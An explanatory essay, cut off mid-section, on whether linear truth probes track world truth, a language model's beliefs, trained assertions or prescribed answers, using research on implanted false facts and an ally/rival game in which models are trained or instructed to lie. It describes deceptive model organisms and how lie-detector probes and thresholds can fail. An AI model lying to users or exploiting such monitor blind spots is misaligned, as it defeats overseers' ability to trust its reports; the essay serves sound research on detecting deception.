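# Do Truth Probes Read What a Language Model Knows or What It Was Recently Trained to Say?

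## Truth probes and the problem of altered beliefs

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to score a statement as true or false. Researchers build one by running the model on statements whose truth they know, recording the numbers the model computes, and fitting a rule that separates the recordings for true statements from those for false ones. They can then apply the rule to new statements. Because the score comes from inside the model, it can differ from what the model writes, which makes probes attractive for checking whether a model's answers are honest.

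Researchers usually fit truth probes on ordinary facts. For example, "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, and a capable model treats it as false and says so when asked. A probe would be equally accurate on such statements whether it tracked the truth, the model's belief or the model's answer. But developers now change models' beliefs on purpose, and afterwards a model may state a falsehood because it has come to believe it or because it has merely learned to recite it. A probe's score is then much harder to interpret.

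### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and the intermediate values are called activations. LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers.

The main pathway through the stack is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel to which every component adds its output. If h(ℓ−1) is the stream as it leaves one layer, the next layer computes

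h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. By the middle layers, the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it.

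A vector of 5,120 numbers is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, with a concept more strongly present the further the point lies along its direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known counterexamples. Linear probes depend on this approximation. Alain and Bengio introduced these probes in 2016, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

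### Fitting a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their probes from short, uncontroversial, templated sentences, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). They wrote one true and one false sentence for each city, drawing the false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been true unusually often, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word.

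They also had to decide which activation to record. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and measured how far each replacement moved the model's verdict from FALSE towards TRUE. The activations that mattered were over the city name, the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and the very end of the prompt. For this model, they chose the residual stream at layer 15, over the full stop. In *Believe It or Not*, a study of false facts planted in models, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead read the final token at layer 35 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

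Next comes the fitting. Write a for a statement's activation, after subtracting the average activation of the whole dataset, and w for the probe's direction. The product w·a multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A logistic probe turns this into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·a), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser adjusts w until the probe gives the correct labels as much probability as it can. (Many versions add a constant inside the brackets. Marks and Tegmark leave it out because they have centred the data.) The mass-mean probe needs no optimiser. Its direction runs from the average false activation to the average true one:

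w = mean of true activations − mean of false activations

A two-dimensional example shows how mass-mean and logistic regression probes differ. Suppose four true statements have activations (3, 1), (1, −1), (2.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and four false ones have (−3, −1), (−1, 1), (−2.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is their difference, (4, 0). A new statement with activation (0.5, 2) scores 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the mass-mean probe classifies it as true. Logistic regression on the same eight points converges on the direction (3, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the groups. Taking w = (3, −1), the new statement scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the logistic regression probe classifies it as false.

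Both probes classify all eight training points correctly but classify the ninth differently, because statements also vary along the vertical axis for reasons unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark identify a weakness of logistic regression, which is that its probe can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel interference from another feature. The tilt helps on data like the training data, and for such data they apply a similar correction to the mass-mean probe, multiplying w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which here turns (4, 0) into (10, −6). But the tilt can cause errors on statements that are unusual along the vertical axis, and a claim that a developer has recently trained into a model may well be unusual along some feature unrelated to truth.

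Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows only that someone can decode the information from the activations. Later layers might never use that information, or the probe might have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth in the training set. One standard check is to refit the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

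### Scoring a statement and scoring an assertion

A truth probe scores a statement regardless of who made it or why. Marks and Tegmark limit "truth" to the factuality of declarative sentences, excluding deception and obedience to instructions. For example, if a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false even though the model did what the user wanted.

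A lie detector assesses whether a model is asserting something it believes to be false. Belief here means a disposition to treat a claim as true across questions, tasks and challenges, and does not imply consciousness. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. Its example is a model that a developer has fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying anything false.

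Not all lie detectors read activations. Cooney and colleagues test one that uses a second language model to read the subject model's written reasoning. Another uses the subject model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the suspected lie. When a lie detector is a probe, its training data usually differ from a truth probe's. Researchers contrast activations recorded when the model is told to be honest with activations recorded when it is told to deceive. They then average the probe's score over the n tokens of a reply, (1/n) Σ w·a, to get one number per answer.

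A lie detector built from a truth probe would flag any sentence that the model asserts and the probe scores as false. This would work only if the score followed the model's beliefs. If the score followed the facts instead, the detector would flag sincere mistakes as lies.

### Thresholds and error rates

Probes output numbers, so someone has to choose a threshold that turns those numbers into decisions an overseer can use, whether the overseer is a person or an automated monitor. For a lie detector, the true positive rate is the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

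The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector separates the groups but ranks them the wrong way round, which can easily happen to a truth probe once someone has altered the facts in question.

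Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the toy detector catches two of the three lies and passes every honest answer, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, the detector misses all three lies and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5, the same as guessing, while its AUROC stays at 0.89.

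Real detectors show the same gap. On models trained to lie, one probe tested by Cooney and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Its threshold, set so that only 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it, discarded most of the signal. Strict thresholds are hard to avoid, because a monitor that checks a million honest messages at a 1% false positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

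### Changing a model's beliefs

Developers have several reasons to make a model believe something false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) starts with safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave well just during the test, so testers would like it to believe it is not being tested. Researchers also implant false beliefs to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some bad behaviour so that others can practise detecting it. A third use is to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

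A more everyday reason is that the world changes and deployed models need new facts. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, point out that even a true update looks just like a false fact when judged against the earlier knowledge it contradicts. The problem of altered beliefs therefore also arises in routine updates, well outside safety laboratories.

The usual tool is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a new, much smaller set of examples. Training makes these examples more probable by adjusting the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation and memory, so many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W +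 BA. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, W holds about 26 million numbers, while B and A at rank 64 hold about 655,000 in total, or 2.5% as many. The training examples can be questions with the new answer or, in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), thousands of generated articles written as though the false fact were true.

Changing a model's weights changes its activations, including those for statements about unrelated subjects. A researcher can keep using a probe fitted before the change (a frozen probe) or fit a new one on the altered model (a refitted probe), and the two may give different scores.

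### The cake at 450°F

To implant one of their false facts, Slocum and colleagues train a model on material that gives 450°F (about 232°C) as the standard temperature for baking a cake. Recipes commonly call for 350°F (about 177°C). The 450°F claim is the implanted fact, and the 350°F claim it should replace is the reference fact.

Even if the training makes the model answer "450°F" whenever a user asks, the model may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger note that developers can train a model to say that it believes something, so behaviour cannot prove belief. Slocum and colleagues look for subtler signs, such as which temperature the model uses when it writes code for a smart oven, or whether it accounts for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. They also fit a truth probe and use it to score both temperatures.

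A probe that tracks the facts of the world should give the same scores as before the training, high for 350°F and low for 450°F. If the probe tracks belief, the two scores should swap if the model has really changed its mind and stay the same otherwise. An overseer who sees only the scores has to infer from them what the model believes, and can wrongly conclude either that its belief has changed or that it hasn't.

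If the probe's scores for the two claims have not changed, the natural conclusion is that the model still believes 350°F is right and is lying when it says 450°F. But if it also sets every oven to 450°F and defends that number under questioning, it is probably not lying. If the scores have swapped, the model seems to believe the false claim, and a lie detector should not flag its answers. However, the scores would also swap if the probe only detected which claim the model had recently been trained to make. The model could then still believe 350°F and be lying, and the probe would not reveal it.

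Statements of the true fact and statements of the implanted one can also both score high, or both score near the middle. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues handle these cases by calculating a margin. They subtract the average score for the implanted fact from the average score for the true fact, then divide the difference by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. Any drift that raises or lowers both sets of scores equally cancels out. A large positive margin after training suggests that the true fact still outranks the implanted one, and a margin near zero or below suggests that the implanted fact has taken its place.

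The harm from a wrong reading depends on why the developer altered the belief. In a safety test, a model that only recites the planted fact may still act on what it believed before, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it acts when nobody is testing it. If the developer wanted to replace a dangerous recipe with a false one, a swapped score that reflects only the recent training would wrongly indicate that the dangerous recipe was gone when the model could still use it.

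## Four things a truth score could be measuring

When a probe gives "cakes bake at 450°F" a high score, the score could reflect any of four things. World truth is whether the claim is true. Belief is the model's disposition to treat it as true. The trained assertion is the claim the model recently learned to state, whether or not it believes it. The prescribed answer is the reply the current context calls for, either because the prompt asks for it or because training has rewarded it in that context. This reply may be false.

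Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the difference between world truth and belief precise. They write down one causal model of the environment as it really is and another of the environment as the AI system represents it. If a question asks for the value of Y, the answer y is truthful when Y = y in the real environment. The answer is honest when y is the most probable value under the system's own model, given what it observes:

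P_system(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_system(Y = ŷ | observations), for every alternative ŷ

A system with a wrong picture of the world can therefore be honest but untruthful. Neither definition involves training or instructions, so the trained assertion and the prescribed answer need separate names.

### Ordinary facts give all four the same labels

The sentence "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is true, a capable model believes it, the model was trained to say it, and a question about Baghdad's location calls for that answer. If the sentence says China instead, none of the four properties holds. The same goes for Spanish translations and the other simple facts that researchers use to train probes. A researcher labeling such sentences 1 or 0 would therefore assign the same labels whichever property they had in mind, and the probe is fitted using only those labels and the model's activations.

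Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list properties beyond these four that would also match the labels on typical probe data, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by the scientific community. They doubt that better data can rule out all of these alternatives. People can reliably label only settled statements, which tend to be in textbooks. A claim about whether a $15 minimum wage raises unemployment might separate truth from consensus, but nobody could label it confidently enough to train a probe.

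### What each candidate predicts for the cake

The cake example shows how the four differ. The table below covers three models that all answer "450°F" when a user asks for the standard baking temperature. Each cell gives the temperature that a probe tracking the property on the left would score higher.

| Property the probe tracks | Trained on 450°F and now believes it | Trained to say 450°F but still believes 350°F | Untrained, but the prompt orders it to say 450°F |
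|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| Belief | 450°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| Trained assertion | 450°F | 450°F | No prediction, as there was no such training |
| Prescribed answer | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |

A probe reads only activations, so its score can track world truth (the top row) only through information the model has retained. If training had erased every trace of 350°F, no probe could recover it.

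An overseer of a fine-tuned model usually wants to use the probe to find out which of the first two columns applies. But both temperatures appear in both columns, so the overseer can learn about the model from the score only if they have some other reason to think the probe tracks belief.

The untrained model is a good place to look for such a reason, because its weights have not changed and simply ordering it to say 450°F presumably doesn't change its belief. If a probe favours 450°F there, it is following the prescribed answer. Even persuasive prompts seem to have a shallow effect. Slocum and colleagues found that models often dropped a prompted claim when another model argued against it, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept theirs. But this test cannot separate belief from world truth, since both favour 350°F. No column can separate the trained assertion from the prescribed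 answer when both make a prediction, either. To separate those two, a researcher could order the fine-tuned model to say 350°F, which changes the prescribed answer but not the trained assertion.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) worked out what happens when two of these candidates have the same labels, and tested it in a small game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and tells rivals the opposite. The user also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change on every trial, so the prescribed answer is not tied to any particular letter.

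| Listener | Secret bit (world truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials, much as researchers usually fit probes in settings where they expect the model to be honest. Logistic regression chooses the direction w that minimises a loss, which depends only on the activations and the labels. On every ally trial, the truth label equals the prescribed-answer label, so fitting a truth probe and fitting a prescribed-answer probe produce the same w. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Collecting more ally trials or checking the probe on held-out ones would not help distinguish the two, because the labels agree on those trials too.

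On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 minus the true bit. AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs, with a tie worth one half. Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with a true bit of 1 the scores 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 the scores 0.9 and 0.3. As a truth probe it gets one pair of the four right (0.4 beats 0.3), for an AUROC of 0.25. As a prescribed-answer probe its positives and negatives trade places, so it gets the other three pairs right and has an AUROC of 0.75. The same thing happens with any scores:

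AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

This identity is arithmetic, so measuring it only tests the code. Jayabahu did so for 751 combinations of experimental run and layer, and the largest deviation was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. A truth AUROC of 0.05 on a deceptive model is the same measurement as an AUROC of 0.95 for the prescribed answer. The probe may therefore have been following the prescribed answer, which is a simpler explanation than the model having learned to hide or discard the truth. Other groups have reported truth or deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 on deceptive models. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those results, only that a score below chance is not enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth.

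### Recovering the bit from a model that always lies

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. Jayabahu trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards of +1 for a true answer to an ally, −1 for a false one, +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a true one. The prompt contained no instruction to lie. After training, the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

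Jayabahu then fitted two truth probes at the final layer, at the position just before the answer. The ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials over three training runs. The mixed-fitted probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. So a linear probe could still recover the true bit, even though the ally-fitted probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order.

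To rank both ally and rival trials correctly, the mixed-fitted probe must use some signal besides the prescribed answer and the listener's identity that correlates with the true bit. A linear rule based only on those two would need a positive weight on the prescribed answer for ally trials and a negative weight for rival trials, but it has a single weight for both.

Other models gave similar results. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to lie to rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 and the mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000. In a Gemma model that Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals, without any reward training, the probes scored 0.015 and 1.000, respectively.

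But equal labels do not force the probe to invert. Under some training settings, a Llama and a Mistral model instead learned to tell allies the truth and give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. The prescribed answer on rival trials was still the opposite of the truth, yet the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth probes. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. The labels were the same at every layer, so they cannot explain why a probe tracks the truth at one depth and reverses it at another.

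The Gemma result also cannot show whether the ally-fitted probe followed the prescribed answer or the answer the model was about to give, because a model that always lies to rivals gives the prescribed answer every time. Comparing the two on trials where the model gave a different answer might settle it, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

The perfect score for mixed fitting warrants more caution than the identity. The mixed-fitted probe trained on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted one on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers of examples. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also needs deceptive examples with known answers, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

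A bigger worry is that the bit is stated in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than any judgement by the model. To check, Jayabahu built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one by reinforcement learning failed. Nobody has yet shown the near-zero and perfect scores together for a fact that a reliably lying model had to infer.

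A score of 1.000 also does not show that the model uses the information. Jayabahu tested this by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the model's activations and checking whether its answers change. On the reward-trained Gemma, adding the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation vector. On the instructed Gemma, the ally-fitted direction changed the answers much more than the mixed-fitted one did, although the mixed-fitted direction was the better probe for truth. In a larger Qwen model, adding a longer vector in the mixed-fitted direction did produce many truthful answers when the true bit was 1. This result is hard to interpret because the same vector was added on every trial and might simply have biased the model towards answering 1.

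### Which candidate existing probes follow

Jayabahu's game has one-token answers and a single secret. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of confusion in probes from earlier research, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was a standard truth probe, trained on sentences about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations.

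Their compliance test comes close to setting world truth against the prescribed answer. The model gets a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13), which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as [11], which follows it. The standard truth probe had an AUROC of 0.070 here, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer above the right one. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked a different test completely backwards. Following a formatting rule is not quite the same as giving a prescribed answer, but a probe that confuses compliance with truth would be unreliable on a model ordered to say 450°F.

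That other test concerns belief. The prompt has the model play a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. The standard truth probe scored 0.621, not far above guessing. The same probe scored 0.982 on a third test, where earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one, so it had apparently learned more than which answer the model was likely to give.

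von Klinski and colleagues also tried a remedy much like mixed fitting. They added yes-or-no questions on which the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, and labelled both possible answers by their factual correctness. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. That is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data with these confusions in mind. More impressively, it scored 0.976 at telling true from false answers when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, where the best earlier probe managed 0.901. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, a probe that reads the answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 on the characters.

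These experiments cannot separate belief from world truth, because von Klinski and colleagues discard every question on which the model's default belief differs from the facts. They define default belief as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) keeps the cases where belief and fact disagree. Lu sampled several answers to each of thousands of questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked the model whether it believed a given answer was correct. This produced right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for world truth should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, while a probe for the model's own judgement should do the reverse.

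Lu's simplest probe took the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, without using the model's judgements. It ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons across four models of up to 14 billion parameters, whether it was fitted on mathematics and tested on films or the reverse. A probe fitted to answers labelled by actual truth can therefore still follow the model's opinion. The test covers only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and a single yes or no is weak evidence of what a model believes. Still, the result suggests that probes tend to follow belief more than truth on questions where a model is sincerely mistaken. Implanted facts differ because the model has also recently been trained in what to say.

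### From prompts to trained beliefs

Jayabahu changed who was asking the question, whereas a developer who implants a fact changes the model's weights. Applying the argument to trained beliefs is therefore an inference beyond Jayabahu's experiments, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ordinary facts, a developer then trains the model to assert a batch of falsehoods, and the researcher scores each reference fact alongside the implanted fact meant to replace it. Labels based on world truth are 1 for every reference fact and 0 for every implanted fact. Labels based on what the model was trained to assert are the reverse, so the probe's AUROCs against the two sets of labels must again sum to one.

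The model's beliefs match the trained assertions if it has accepted all the implanted facts, and world truth if it has accepted none of them. An AUROC of 0.1 for world truth might therefore mean that the model's beliefs have changed and the probe is tracking them, or that the model is lying and the probe is tracking what it learned to say. It might also mean that the change in weights has moved the activations and the old probe no longer fits them. Refitting the probe creates another ambiguity, as Jayabahu found when refitted and frozen probes disagreed about the same trials.

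The problem carries over to language models, but the remedy, mixed fitting, carries over less well. Mixed fitting worked in the game because Jayabahu knew the secret bit on every rival trial. A researcher can add implanted facts to the probe's training data and label them by whether they are actually true. But if the model sincerely believes those facts, these labels train the probe to contradict the model's beliefs. To fit a probe for belief, the researcher would already need to know which implanted facts the model believes.

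Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training models to be honest. Suppose an evaluator rewards a model's answers and makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations. The developer wants a model that reports its own beliefs, but a training method that has no preference among equally capable models may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead. Both models would give the same answers during training, because the evaluator always approves the honest answer. The theorem covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out progress by looking inside the model. However, people also supply the labels for truth probes, so a probe can similarly learn to predict the labellers' judgment instead of the model's belief.

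### What would justify the word "belief"

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs at all. Emily Bender and her co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model only predicts which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs beliefs about companies to make any. Tracking what is true could likewise help a model predict text. They do not conclude that models have beliefs, since only some environments reward accurate beliefs, and they consider the question largely empirical.

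Different theories of belief call for different evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an essay on whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, contrasts popular dispositional theories with representationalism, which requires more of a system's internal structure. In Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, believing a claim means being inclined to do what would usually get you what you want if that claim and your other beliefs were true. On this view, a model that sets every oven to 450°F and plans around hot ovens meets much of the standard for believing that ovens should be set to 450°F, whatever its activations look like. A probe would then be indirect evidence of belief, and behaviour would take priority if the two conflicted.

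In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) focused on the model's internal representations. They argued that a language model's behaviour is too limited to support firm conclusions about its beliefs, and that the usual methods for people, such as offering bets, do not work on a system that has no use for money. The point about limited behaviour is weaker now that models write software and use tools, as in the tasks that Slocum and colleagues set. But a model could still act as if it believed a claim that it does not believe. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like, which it can satisfy to different degrees.

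Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, which still leaves room for false beliefs. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify the speaker's mistakes later. Similarly, a researcher would validate a probe on questions about capitals before trusting it on questions about cakes. But accuracy alone is a weak test. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements, and the probes were about 82% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%.

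Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If a probe scores "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, it should score the negation as false and a paraphrase as true. Some researchers have tried to find beliefs through coherence alone, by fitting a probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, without any truth labels. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, the probes met the condition almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had simply learned which sentences contained a negation. A more general problem is that many other properties are just as coherent as truth. For any property Q of a statement x,

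P(x is true and has Q) + P(x is false or lacks Q) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass as easily as a probe for "true".

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a direction fitted on statements about cities also works on statements about cakes. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons. A model that stored its beliefs differently for every topic might still have beliefs, but nobody could use a probe trained on one topic to read its beliefs about another.

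The last criterion is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to output. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is always wrong about stocks. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that the model doesn't use, because the fitting procedure rewards the probe for matching labels, regardless of what the model does with the information. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probe may be an example. It read the secret bit perfectly from the reward-trained Gemma, but pushing along its direction hardly changed what the model told rivals.

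Tests of use are difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Accurate beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform or to deceive, but its output would differ. In the cake example, a researcher could shift the activations for the 450°F claim towards "false" and see whether the model writes different code for the smart oven. A change in the temperature setting would be better evidence of belief than a change in the answer to a direct question, because that answer could be a learned reply.

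Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria for a model at one point in time. They considered how a model's beliefs before and after training should relate, but chose to set no rule for a model whose weights are changing. A probe might therefore meet all four criteria on the original model and fail them after fine-tuning, so a researcher who wants to read an implanted belief would have to rerun the tests on the altered model.

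## Where truth directions come from and how far they reach

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next token. Correctly predicting a falsehood reduces its loss just as much as correctly predicting a fact, so it is not obvious why its activations would separate true statements from false ones. The explanation also bears on which of the four candidates a probe is likely to follow once a developer changes what the model has learned.

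An early proposal, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), suggested that models group writers who share features into personas, some more truthful than others, and use the persona to tell true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

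They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled mentions were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%. This is modest support, because such labels usually record whether an event happened according to the article, and an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place isn't making a false claim.

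### A one-layer model that learns to track truth

To see how the separation could arise, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language. Each training example has two subjects and two attributes in the order x, y, x′, y′, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than to give the correct second attribute the probability

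P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

where g(x′) is the correct attribute of x′ and |A| is the number of possible attributes. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 512 attributes, this is just over 0.8 every time. But a model that checks the first pair can raise the probability to nearly 1 after a correct attribute and drop it to 1/512 after a wrong one. With many attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by about

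H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8. The saving peaks at 1 bit when half the examples are false, and is only 0.08 bits when 1% are.

The simplest version of their model has a single attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. Training teaches this layer two lookups. Given a subject, it adds the attribute it has memorised for that subject and subtracts the subject itself. Given an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. If all the weights are 1, the total is

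(memorised attribute of x − y) + (memorised subject of y − x)

After "capital of France, Paris", both brackets are zero. After "capital of France, Rome", the first bracket is Paris minus Rome and the second is the capital of Italy minus the capital of France. The resulting vector has four entries of size 1, so its squared length is 4.

A linear probe can use this difference only after layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Before that step, false statements leave remainders that point in many directions around the true ones. Suppose every vector also has a shared component of size 1. A true statement's vector then has length 1, so rescaling leaves the shared component at 1, while a false statement's vector has length √5, so rescaling shrinks the shared component to about 0.45. A probe can then separate the two groups by that component alone. The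 same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one, which reduces the loss.

In this model, "true" means that a statement matches what the model has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues count an attribute as true if it is the frequent one for a subject in the training data, so a misconception that dominated the data would also count as true. Of the four candidates, this is the closest to belief, although a memorised association is still far from being a belief.

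The model memorised the facts before the linear separation appeared. In a version that also trained the attention, with 512 subjects and 1% false examples, it had memorised them within 1,000 batches, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first pair. The linear separation appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, roughly when the model learned to be less confident after a falsehood. The separation emerged later when only one example in a thousand was false, and in this version it never emerged without false examples.

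Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, which was not trained on their artificial data. The correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activation at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. These tests confirm that false context lowers a real model's confidence in correct answers and that the truth direction is involved, but they do not confirm the mechanism, because a model that had learned its truth direction some other way could behave identically. Ravfogel and colleagues call the small model a proof of concept and doubt that large models work in exactly this way.

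### One false claim among accurate ones

The toy model suggests what should happen when a developer places a false claim in otherwise accurate documents. This is an inference, because Ravfogel and colleagues did not implant facts in a trained model.

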